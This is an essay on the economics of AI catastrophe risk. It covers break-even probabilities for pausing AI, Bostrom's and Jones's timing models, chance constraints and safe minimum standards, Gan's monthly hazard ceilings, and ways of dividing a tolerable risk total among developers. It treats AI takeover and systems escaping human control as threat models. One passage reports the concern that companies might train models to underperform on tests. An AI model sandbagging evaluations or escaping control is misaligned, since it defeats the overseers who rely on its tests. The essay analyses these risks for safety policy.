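A delay costs so much because it postpones the benefits of AI. Suppose AI would eventually make Americans 30% richer than they would otherwise be. If that whole rise in income comes a year later, each person loses 30% of a year's income, or about $27,000. Suppose AI would also eventually lead to medicines that cut the yearly risk of death, about 1 in 100, by a tenth. A year's delay then exposes each person to an extra 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, a loss valued at $10,000. The total is $37,000 per person for each year of delay.

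A long delay can be justified under these assumptions if it removes enough of the risk. The ten-year delay that most respondents supported in the Queensland survey would remove 90% of the risk, so it would break even at a 4.1% risk. The question put the risk at 5%, so their choice was reasonable even at these high costs.

The benefits of AI could be much larger than this. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for very fast growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. He values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI therefore costs 6% of a year's consumption (1% of six years' worth) and adds 10%.

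As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and a year of life becomes worth more dollars. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the next year's growth then just offsets the risk. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

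The result is also sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2% instead of 1%, another year of AI costs 12% of a year's consumption and adds only 10%, so nobody should use it at all.

A richer version of the model compares adopting AI permanently with never adopting it, when all the danger comes at the moment of adoption. The highest risk worth accepting is also the probability of catastrophe at which a permanent ban that removes the whole risk would break even.

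| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth adds surprisingly little to well-being. In the model's units, an average American's well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich they become. Going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. But growth of 2% a year would provide about half of that gain anyway, so the justifiable risk falls to 7.1%.

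Longer lives don't lose value in this way. The model discounts the future by 1% a year, plus another 1% a year for each person's chance of dying. Halving the death rate raises the discounted length of a life from 50 years to 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth as much as 50 years for certain, so the longer lives alone justify a 25% risk. The case for a ban therefore depends far more on whether AI would greatly extend lives than on whether it would bring 10% growth or unlimited wealth.

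Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and unlimited consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. The 91% figure depends on counting a permanently faster-growing population as a benefit, which not everyone would accept.

We can't use these figures to decide whether to delay AI, because the model leaves out that option. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until no further safety work can lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and assumed that AI would then bring 30% growth a year. The pause was worthwhile only if extra consumption lost value slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut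 the risk to 0.9%. Houlden warns against taking the numbers literally.

### Bostrom's case for a short delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives medical progress even more weight. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone alive will die without some medical breakthrough. He counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which means an average of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, launching now rather than never lengthens the average life when:

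(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to delay a launch when safety work keeps lowering the risk. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting the first year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die of other causes that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so about 2% of people die because of the wait, which roughly cancels the gain. The best delay is eight months. If the risk halves every year instead, the best delay is 2.6 years, by which time the risk is about 3%.

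On these assumptions, a year's delay that removes a tenth of the risk breaks even at a risk of about 19%. Under the assumptions in the table of measures, the same delay breaks even at 3.7%. Most of the difference comes from medicine, because Bostrom assumes that AI would cut the death rate by 97%, while the table uses a cut of 10%.

The best time to pause may be after developers have built the system but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the finished system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system is built, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for the five years after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, exactly as long as the two faster periods combined. He therefore suggests moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly. These rates are assumptions,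 and the advice would change if safety researchers learned less from the system than he expects.

The best delay also varies from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to bring, so waiting a year adds nothing to their risk of dying. Someone with a 5% chance of dying this year should want to wait a year to cut the risk from AI by a tenth only if that risk is above about a third.

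In *Full Speed Ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the forum discussion of the paper, one commenter objected that people care about things that counting years of life leaves out, such as the world not ending. Another argued that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on very slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

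The objection about earlier generations is slightly overstated, since a very slim chance of success would fail the 97% test. But if people in 1800 had been offered a gamble with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of 1,400-year lives, the same reasoning implies that they should have accepted it. Accepting would have meant a 50% chance that nobody alive today was ever born.

Leaving out future people greatly raises the break-even probability. If they count for nine times as much in total as the people now alive, extinction destroys ten times as much value, while a year's delay harms existing people no more than before. The break-even probability for the one-year delay then falls from about 19% to 2.4%.

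### Cheap steps that yield information

A government that is unsure about an expensive measure can often pay for evidence first. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that we live in a dangerous world, where AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction, and otherwise there is no danger. The overall risk is 2%, well below the 7.4% at which the ten-year halt breaks even. But in the dangerous world the halt would be worth $1 million per person and cost $370,000, a net gain of $630,000. Finding out which world we are in is therefore worth up to a tenth of that, or $63,000 per person.

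The research programme in the table costs $29 per person. It would be worth funding even if it removed no risk directly and had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of revealing which world we are in before it was too late to halt. Imperfect evidence would also be valuable. If tests always detected the dangerous world but also flagged a tenth of safe ones, mistaken halts would cost an average of $33,000 per person, and the tests would still be worth about $30,000.

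Bostrom finds a much smaller benefit from testing, at most 3.6%, partly because the tests he imagines are infrequent and can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Testing can either lengthen or shorten the pause before launch. In one of his scenarios it lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another it shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results let developers launch early. He adds that tests help only if whoever decides on the launch is willing to act on the results.

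A pause is also more valuable when it can be reversed. A government can lift a pause if the evidence is reassuring, but it may be unable to recall a system that has escaped human control. This is a good reason to prefer a pause to a launch when their expected losses are close. The reason is weaker if the pause is likely to become permanent, one of the dangers Bostrom lists, because people would then lose all the benefits of AI rather than a few years of them.

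The case for delay also depends on how people learn about the danger. Gan cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman in which society learns about a technology's risks as time passes, which favours gradual adoption. He contrasts this with work by Gans in which people learn by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. If the most useful evidence about advanced AI comes from systems in wide use, a pause before deployment would produce less of it.

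### Measures that raise the risk

Some measures have no break-even probability because they would make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose the leading developer faces a risk p and would remove a tenth of it by pausing for a year. Suppose also that the pause gives a less careful rival, whose system would be twice as dangerous, a 20% chance of launching first. The total risk with the pause is:

0.8 × 0.9p + 0.2 × 2p = 1.12p

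The pause raises the risk by 12%, so its effectiveness is −12%. No value of p can justify it, even if it costs nothing, and a higher p makes it more harmful. It would reduce the risk only if the rival's chance of launching first were below 9%.

This result depends on the rival's system being more dangerous than the leader's. If it is no more dangerous, as Soares's view suggests, the pause lowers the total risk to 0.8 × 0.9p + 0.2p = 0.92p. People who agree that the risk is high can therefore disagree about whether one country should pause, depending on how much safer they think its developers are than its rival's.

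Bostrom warns that a pause could also backfire by pushing development into military or secret programmes, or by letting chips and algorithms keep improving so that AI advances dangerously fast when the pause ends. He thinks it is safer for a leading developer to pause on its own and use its lead to take precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, which leaves little time for safety work.

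Even safety research could increase the risk. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, observes that selfish developers who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be good for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always help. For example, a developer might be willing to launch a system only if its chance of killing everyone is below 30%. A technique that lowers the risk from 40% to 25% would then lead that developer to launch a system they would otherwise have held back.

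## Rules that limit the chance of disaster instead of weighing it

A developer who launches a system only if its chance of killing everyone is below 30% is applying a limit that comes from weighing gains against losses. Other rules set the limit first and exclude options that are too dangerous before anyone compares benefits, so nobody has to put a value on the disaster. Such rules developed separately in industrial planning, investment and conservation.

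### Chance constraints and safety-first rules

A chance constraint allows only options whose probability of disaster stays below a fixed level. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, introduced the method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. If α is the highest acceptable probability, the planner's problem is:

maximise expected benefit, subject to P(disaster) ≤ α

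Suppose a fuel company's weekly demand averages 100 tankers and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The company wants to maximize profit while keeping the chance of running out in any week to at most 1%. Only 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the company must stock at least 100 + 2.33 × 10, or about 123 tankers. This calculation replaces the limit on probability with a fixed minimum stock. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, gave conditions under which planners can remove all the random elements from a problem in this way.

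Safety-first rules come from investment. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors should choose whatever makes a disastrous return least likely. An investor may know only the average return m and its standard deviation σ. If d is the level that counts as disaster, and m is above it, then whatever the distribution of returns:

P(return ≤ d) ≤ σ² / (m − d)²

Suppose a return of −10% would ruin an investor. If an investment has an average return of 10% and a standard deviation of 5%, the chance of ruin is at most (5/20)², or 6.25%. If another has an average return of 14% and a standard deviation of 8%, the upper bound is (8/24)², or 11%. An investor who goes by these bounds should choose the first, despite its lower average return. The bounds can be very loose, however. If the first investment's returns followed a bell curve, the true chance of ruin would be about 1 in 30,000.

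In 1955 Lester Telser proposed a less cautious version, a form of chance constraint, in which the investor considers only options whose chance of disaster is below a fixed level and picks the one with the highest expected return. Roy's bound is of little use for AI because nobody has a record of returns from which to calculate m and σ, but both rules also work with direct estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

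### The safe minimum standard

The economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the safe minimum standard in 1952 for resources that nobody can restore once they are gone. For an endangered species, the standard means keeping enough animals and habitat for the species to survive. The usual modern version, from Bishop's *Endangered Species and Uncertainty* (1978), is to avoid extinction unless the social cost is unacceptably large.

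*The Economics of Endangered Species*, an earlier working paper by Bishop (1977), applies the rule to the California condor, a vulture with about 50 birds left at the time. Its last major nesting area looked promising for oil. Bishop put the cost of leaving the area undeveloped at no more than about $3 million a year, roughly 1% of what Americans spent on chewing gum. He didn't try to estimate what the condor was worth. He argued that nobody can foresee which species will turn out to matter, so the useful question is how much the present generation will give up to avoid imposing an unknown loss on later ones.

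Ciriacy-Wantrup had justified the standard by minimax, the rule of choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Bishop thought this too cautious. If losing the condor could cost at most $300 million, then under minimax society would pay as much as $299,999,999 to save it, however unlikely that loss was. He preferred to compare the standard to fire insurance, which people buy only when it doesn't cost too much.

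Ready and Bishop (1991), in *Endangered Species and the Safe Minimum Standard*, pointed out a worse problem with minimax. One can describe the decision whether to preserve a species as either of two equally plausible games against nature, and minimax favours preservation in one and extinction in the other. The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a halt means a loss of 50 and a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000. If the halt would certainly work and the only doubt is whether AI is dangerous, the worst possible loss is 50 with the halt and 1,000 without it, so minimax favours the halt. If AI is certainly dangerous and the only doubt is whether the halt would work, the worst possible loss is 1,050 with the halt and 1,000 without it, so minimax favours going ahead, even if the halt has a 90% chance of working. Ready and Bishop concluded that the safe minimum standard is intuitively appealing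 but that game theory can't justify it.

The insurance version holds up against this objection, but it is a clear guide only when protection is cheap. Safety research at $29 per person would easily meet the standard. A ten-year halt at $370,000 per person would take about 40% of national income for a decade, and the standard provides no way to judge whether that is too much.

### The same choice under each rule

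Suppose a government must choose among three ways of developing AI, whose benefits are measured in arbitrary units. The expected value of each is its benefit minus the probability of catastrophe times the loss.

| Option | Benefit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value if the loss is 1,000 | Expected value if the loss is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 5% | 50 | −900 |
| Careful | 90 | 1% | 80 | −110 |
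| Very slow | 40 | 0.1% | 39 | 20 |

The careful option has the highest expected value if the loss is 1,000, but the very slow option does if the loss is 20,000. A chance constraint of 0.5% allows only the very slow option, whatever the loss. Roy's rule leads to the same choice because that option has the lowest chance of catastrophe. Under the safe minimum standard, the government should also choose it unless giving up 50 units of benefit is unacceptable.

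Whether the rules agree with expected value therefore depends on the size of the loss, which they leave out. The careful and very slow options have equal expected value when the loss is about 5,600. A government that imposes the 0.5% limit is acting as if the loss were at least that large, even if no one has considered the figure.

The implied figure also changes from one decision to the next. If the careful option offered benefits of 400 instead of 90, the limit would still exclude it, but the loss would have to be at least 40,000 to justify that choice. The most serious objection to a fixed limit is that it can require a very large sacrifice in one case and a trivial one in another for the same reduction in risk.

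### Problems at the limit

A tiny change in an estimate can also reverse the decision. If the careful option's chance of catastrophe were 0.51%, the 0.5% limit would rule it out and leave the government with a benefit of 40. At 0.49%, the government could choose it and get 90. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, the careful option's expected value differs by only 0.2 between the two cases.

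Sometimes every option exceeds the limit. In the earlier example of a developer with an equally dangerous rival, a year's pause lowered the total risk by 8%. For a country that starts with a 10% risk of extinction, such a pause would lower the risk to 9.2%. Both risks are above a 0.5% limit, so the rule forbids both pausing and not pausing. With an expected-value calculation, the country would at least compare the reduction of 0.8 percentage points with the drawbacks of pausing.

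One remedy is to add an instruction to choose the least dangerous option if none meets the limit. *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (Roumasset, 2023) defends a related approach, called lexicographic safety first, as a more realistic account of poor farmers' decisions than expected utility theory. "Lexicographic" means that the farmer ranks aims in strict order, with avoiding disaster ahead of income. That order makes sense for a family close to starvation. But in the country's choice, the added instruction would require the pause however much the country had to give up, even if the pause lowered the risk only from 10% to 9.99%.

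### When a test seems to make things worse

Learning more can look harmful under a chance constraint. Suppose the limit is 2%, so the government may choose the careful option, which has a 1% risk. That 1% comes from a one in ten chance that the system is of a dangerous type, which would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time. Otherwise the system is harmless. Without tests, the government chooses the careful option and gets a benefit of 90.

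Now suppose a test would reveal the type. If the system is harmless, the government goes ahead. If it is dangerous, the risk is 10%, so the government has to switch to the very slow option. The average benefit is:

0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85

The test appears to be worth −5. A test that caught only half of the dangerous systems would appear to be worth −2.5, so the better test looks worse. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found this pattern in an example where partial information had negative value and perfect information was worth even less.

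The test has also cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.01%, but under the chance constraint, reducing a risk that was already allowed counts for nothing. If we count the catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, the test raises the expected value from 80 to 84.9, so it is worth having. In 1985 R. Jagannathan showed that information never has a negative value if the planner maximises a utility function, which assigns a value to every outcome. *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987) replied that this solves a different problem and does not resolve examples like Blau's. That seems right. Assigning a value to disaster removes the anomaly, but a main reason for using a limit was to avoid assigning one.

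For AI, the practical problem is that a developer that already complies with the limit has a reason not to test whether its system is more dangerous than it thought. A regulator could require the tests. It could also apply the limit before testing, to the plan's average risk across all possible test results, so that testing never reduced what the developer was allowed to do. But the developer could then launch a system that tests had shown to have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, because the plan's average risk was only 1%.

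Some critics reject chance constraints altogether. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) called the technique "seriously deficient" for modelling practical decisions. They compared it with recourse models, in which the planner includes the cost of correcting a failure afterwards. *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* said that Hogan, Morris and Thompson had analysed a simple example incorrectly. Their comparison suits a fuel company, which can buy emergency supplies at a known price. Nobody can correct extinction afterwards, so the comparison is less damaging to limits on that risk.

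### Why a government might still want a limit

People may be unable to agree on the value of everything that extinction would destroy. The break-even probability for the 20-year safety programme ranged from 0.9% to almost zero, depending on how much future generations count. A limit on risk lets people who disagree about this adopt the same rule. It also avoids the most extreme demands of expected value. If the loss in the three-option example were above 40 million, expected value would favour giving up the very slow option's entire benefit of 40 just to lower its risk from 0.1% to 0.0999%, which a 0.5% limit doesn't require.

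Limits also give developers fewer ways to argue for what they already want to do. Under an expected-value rule, with a loss of 1,000, a company could defend the fast option by claiming that its benefit was 131 instead of 100. Under a 0.5% limit, an option with a 5% risk is ruled out whatever benefit the company claims. The company could still understate the risk, which is a serious weakness, but a regulator would have only one number to check.

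How well anyone can audit a limit depends on what it covers. If the fuel company keeps its promise, it will run out about once every two years, and an inspector can count the shortages. An inspector can't audit a limit on the risk of extinction by counting extinctions. The inspector can check that an AI developer's estimate is below the limit and that independent people made it, but these checks don't show that the estimate is right.

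Bishop found that the two approaches differ less in practice than in theory. Economists who weighed the costs and benefits of preserving natural environments knew that they couldn't measure some of the benefits, so they too recommended preservation unless the measurable cost was unacceptably large.

### A monthly ceiling with a deadline

In the November paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026), whose earlier model moved computing power from customers to safety research, asks whether a regulator can make two promises at once. The first is a ceiling on the monthly hazard, for which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of 1% per company. The second is a deadline, under which each advance in capability must arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake.

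As in the earlier model, the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, with a 75% chance over 18 months of development at full speed. Gan separates the danger of operating the current model from the danger of advancing to a stronger one. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

monthly hazard = (danger of operating + danger of advancing) × e^(−S)

Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, so safety research must cut the hazard by a factor of 57, or 5.8 halvings. At the productivity Gan assumes for safety research, one halving takes 2.9 months even if the company spends all its computing power on it. Keeping the first promise therefore takes at least 17.2 months.

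The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 more. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy can keep both promises. A regulator who makes both therefore needs evidence that safety research is at least that productive, but nobody has yet measured how much it reduces the hazard.

Gan then describes a policy that can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level. For the first year, the company uses all its computing power for safety and doesn't make its models more capable. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow the original development path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At the 0.69 level, this policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received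 over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

The comparison slightly mixes two cases, because the 75% assumes full productivity. If safety research were only half as productive, the risk at full speed would be 93.5%, so at 0.69 the policy's benefit is probably larger than it appears from the headline figures.

The ceiling alone guarantees much less than the policy achieves. A hazard just below 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, no better than the 75% at full speed. If a company slows down whenever it reaches the ceiling and moves the freed computing power into safety, the chance is still 64.5%. If safety research is half as productive but the full-speed risk is still 75%, slowing down this way raises the chance to about 82%, because the company spends so many more months with dangerous models that the total risk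 rises despite the lower monthly hazard.

A monthly ceiling can also rule out the plan with the lowest total risk. In one version, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive, but half of what researchers learn early on stops being useful. A 12-month pause then works best if it begins in the tenth month, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points. A ceiling of 0.15 a month rules out that pause because it wouldn't protect the final models well enough. The best permitted pause begins more than four months later and lowers the chance by 43.2 points.

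Under Gan's main assumptions, it is best to pause at the very start, whereas Bostrom suggests moving quickly and pausing once the system exists. They disagree mostly about whether safety research on today's models will protect much stronger ones. Gan's main scenario assumes it will, but nobody knows whether that is true.

A ceiling also doesn't determine how far below it a company should go. At the assumed productivity, the version of Gan's policy that gives up the least loses 4.1% of five years' services and leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Putting all the spare computing power into safety loses 13% and leaves a 2% chance. Both comply, so a regulator who looks only at the ceiling and the lost services would choose the first. Many people would surely give up another 9% of those services to cut the chance of permanently losing control of AI by six percentage points. To make that choice,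 a regulator has to weigh the risk against the lost services, as HSE weighs risk against cost when it expects firms to keep reducing risks that are already tolerable.

The scenario's numbers are again judgements, not estimates. The 75% full-speed risk comes from the AI Futures Project. The productivity of safety research comes from the group's view that strict safety rules would cut that risk to about 40%. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause. When Gan reruns the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, the required productivity stays the same, but this is because the ceiling falls in proportion, to 0.0037 a month for the 10% risk.

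Gan sets the ceiling at the level where slowing down to stay below it uses up exactly the 12 months allowed. It therefore reflects how much delay a regulator thinks the country can accept, not a view of what risk is tolerable. Over a year, it would permit a 45% chance of catastrophe. If losing control killed everyone, that would be more than 4,000 times HSE's tolerability limit.

A regulator could instead fix the shares of computing power that companies devote to safety and development, which are easier to observe than the hazard. The date of each advance would then be predictable, but the risk would depend on how productive safety research proved to be. If safety research achieved nothing, one such rule would slow development and thereby raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Gan notes that a limit on the hazard accumulated over the whole period would cap the probability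 of catastrophe directly, but would have the same problem of fitting in enough safety research before the deadline.

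## Dividing a tolerable total among developers, training runs and years

A limit on the risk from each company or model doesn't limit the total, because the total also depends on how many companies and models there are. Caputo and colleagues observe that discussions of AI risk management often focus on individual companies, although society accepts the risk from all of them together.

Suppose that n activities each have a chance r of causing a catastrophe, independently of each other. Their total risk follows the formula that turned a yearly risk into a long-run one, with activities in place of years:

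1 − (1 − r)^n

Suppose a government allows a 0.1% risk of extinction for each training run, the computation that produces a new model. If five developers each complete four runs a year, the total risk is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2% a year. Over ten years, or 200 runs, it is 18%, even though every developer complied with the limit.

When the risks are small, each run's share of a total risk R is very close to R divided by the number of runs, n. To keep the total within HSE's tolerability limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, each of the 20 runs could carry a risk of at most 1 in 200,000, a limit 200 times stricter than 0.1%. If the number of developers doubled, each run's share would have to halve.

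A limit therefore has to state whose risk it covers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. It recommends that each developer state its own tolerance until regulators set one. One of its examples is a chance of at most 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The total is capped at 10% if that limit covers all language models, but it could reach 65% if ten developers each adopted the limit for their own models and their risks were independent.

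### One in a billion per flight-hour

Aviation's best-known limit is one share of a larger total. Regulators started from the historical rate of serious accidents, took the part due to aircraft systems, and divided it among the ways in which those systems could fail catastrophically. Some round numbers show how this can lead to one in a billion. Suppose planes have one serious accident per million flight-hours, aircraft systems cause a tenth of these accidents, and a plane has 100 possible failures that could bring it down. Each failure's share is then:

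1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight-hour

Campos and colleagues describe the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents as one in a billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single plane. That limit applies to each type of failure, so a plane with 100 possible types could have one such accident about every 1,140 years.

Even the limit for the whole plane doesn't cap the number of accidents. At one per 10 million flight-hours, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would average five accidents a year, and a fleet twice the size would average ten. Because extinction would be final, an AI regulator would have to set the total tolerable risk first and reduce each share as the industry grew.

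The regulator also couldn't start from a historical rate of catastrophes, the way aviation did. That method has the drawback of carrying forward whatever level of risk people had already tolerated.

### Three companies at 1% a month

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) starts from a tolerable total risk for AI. Under its most ambitious proposal, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to keep its risk below a limit. The catastrophe in question is an irreversible AI takeover, which would disempower humanity and might kill everyone.

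In the project's example figures for Gan's model, a full-speed transition to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of takeover, which regulation could cut to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. The project divides the 40% among three companies and arrives at roughly 1% a month for each.

Probabilities this large don't simply add up, so we have to convert the 40% into a cumulative hazard, which does:

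−ln(1 − 0.4) = 0.51

Each company's share is 0.17, which allows 17 months at a risk of 1% a month. As a check, three companies over 17 months make 51 company-months, and the combined risk is 1 − 0.99^51, or about 40%.

The transition takes about seventeen months at full speed, but the limit is meant to slow it down. As with Gan's ceiling, a slower transition raises the total that a monthly limit allows. Over 30 months, a limit of 1% a month would allow a total of about 60%, and keeping the total at 40% would mean lowering the limit to 0.57% a month.

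The AI Futures Project also expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so it would set the highest monthly limit above 1%. A company that ran a 0.2% risk in each of the first nine months of an 18-month transition could run a 1.7% risk in each of the last nine. It makes sense to let companies carry over unused risk, but without a separate monthly limit, a company could save its whole share and take a 16% risk in a single month.

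The project itself calls 1% a month enormously high compared with aviation's one in a billion, but the aviation figure is an hourly limit for one type of aircraft failure. A risk of 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, which is about 14,000 times the aviation limit, not 10 million times. The number of possible victims matters far more than this correction. If a takeover would kill everyone, each company's 1% risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths a month.

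The project thinks the United States could achieve the 40% total alone, but it doesn't claim that this level of risk is tolerable. If both estimates are right and a longer halt is impossible, 40% is clearly better than 75%. But if governments could arrange a longer halt, the example is a reason to seek one.

The project acknowledges several problems with its proposal. The proposal depends on accurate assessors, but the evaluation organisation METR gave no numerical estimates in its recent outside review of AI companies' risks. Companies would press assessors for low figures, and a hostile government could use these subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. Assessments of near-term risk might also neglect long-run safety research and the danger that someone steals a model. The point at which a takeover becomes irreversible is hard to define. It could be when a chief executive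 can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, or only after a billion people have died, by which time governments might be powerless.

### Ways to divide the total

Suppose a regulator has capped the total risk of catastrophe from four developers at 1% a year. Equal shares would give each about 0.25%. This rule is simple, but a developer could increase its share by splitting into two companies, and a developer with no dangerous projects would receive an allowance it didn't need. If the regulator assigned shares to training runs instead, a developer could combine two runs or split one, whichever allowed it more risk.

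A regulator could instead give larger shares to developers with more capable systems, on the grounds that those systems are riskier and probably more useful. But that rewards whoever builds the most dangerous system first, and gives the others a reason to exaggerate their systems' capabilities. Stricter limits for more capable systems would give developers a reason to understate them. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might train models to underperform on tests, though it thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks.

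Another of the project's proposals would in effect divide development among companies in proportion to their computing power. Each company would have to spend at least 70% of its computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. A company could get around the rule by having a customer generate training data and sell it back, so the project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors can measure computing power much more easily than risk, but as Gan's model showed, the risk can vary even when the use of computing power is fixed.

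With tradable shares, the regulator sets the total risk and developers buy and sell shares of it. A developer that finds a cheaper way to make its systems safer can sell the shares it no longer needs, so safety work happens where it costs least. Caputo and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a single system with their "risk budget". The company can choose any safeguards that bring the system's risk down to a socially acceptable level, and this freedom also rewards anyone who invents a cheaper safeguard.

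Trading makes errors in the risk estimates more harmful. Suppose a developer with a true risk of 0.25% persuades the assessors that it is 0.10%, and sells the other 0.15% of its share. When the buyer uses it, the real total rises to 1.15%, although the recorded total is still 1%. Developers have a reason to understate their risk under any limit, but trading also pays them to do it. The richest developer might also buy every share and become the only one in control of the most advanced AI.

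The simplest rule to administer is probably first come, first served, where the regulator approves projects until their combined risk reaches the year's total. It is also the worst for safety, because developers would rush to apply with poor safety assessments or reserve shares of the total for projects they might never start. A developer that spent longer on testing could find none of the total left.

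Equal shares seem the best of the four methods for now, if the regulator counts companies with the same owner as one. They waste some of the total on developers that don't need it, but no developer can get a larger share by building something more dangerous, applying sooner or selling risk that exists only on paper. Trading would become more attractive if assessors learned to estimate risks well.

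New developers complicate any division. If the regulator gave each of the four 0.2% and kept 0.2% in reserve, it could admit one newcomer. To admit a second, it would have to cut everyone's share. Refusing would give the established companies a legal barrier against competition, which they would have a strong interest in keeping. The regulator might also want a reserve in case its estimates are too low, but it couldn't use the same 0.2% for both purposes.

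### Shared flaws and models that nobody can recall

The formula for adding risks assumes that the activities succeed or fail independently, but developers often use similar methods. Suppose there is a nine in ten chance that their common training method is safe, and a one in ten chance that every run using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. The average risk per run is 0.1%, as in the first example, but the total over 200 runs is:

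0.1 × (1 − 0.99^200) = 8.7%

This is about half of the 18% for independent runs, because the risk is concentrated in a world where several runs might each have caused the catastrophe, and it can happen only once. Adding the shares, which gives 20% here, never understates the total if each share is right, so it is a cautious rule when nobody knows how closely the risks are linked.

However, the shares may not all be right. The 200 runs carry an 87% risk in the dangerous world and none in the safe world. A limit based on the average would be far too loose in the first and needlessly strict in the second, so testing the common method would be more useful than dividing the risk more finely. Systems can also cause harm by interacting. Caputo and colleagues point out that this harm is hard to predict, and an assessor who examines each system separately could miss it altogether.

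Companies make similar mistakes when they judge a new model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline such as a competitor's model. If a terrorist could already get dangerous instructions from one model, a second that gives the same instructions may add very little risk. But if two systems each have an independent 5% chance of escaping human control, the second raises the total chance of an escape from 5% to 9.75%. Its developer can't excuse the added risk by pointing out that the first system is just as dangerous.

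The total can also creep upwards if developers judge each new model's risk against that of the last model released. If two companies take turns to release models, each up to 10% riskier than the last, the risk per model can rise 2.6-fold in ten releases without any single large step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of this "boiling frog" effect and notes that developers compare their models with several baselines, including human performance and their own earlier models.

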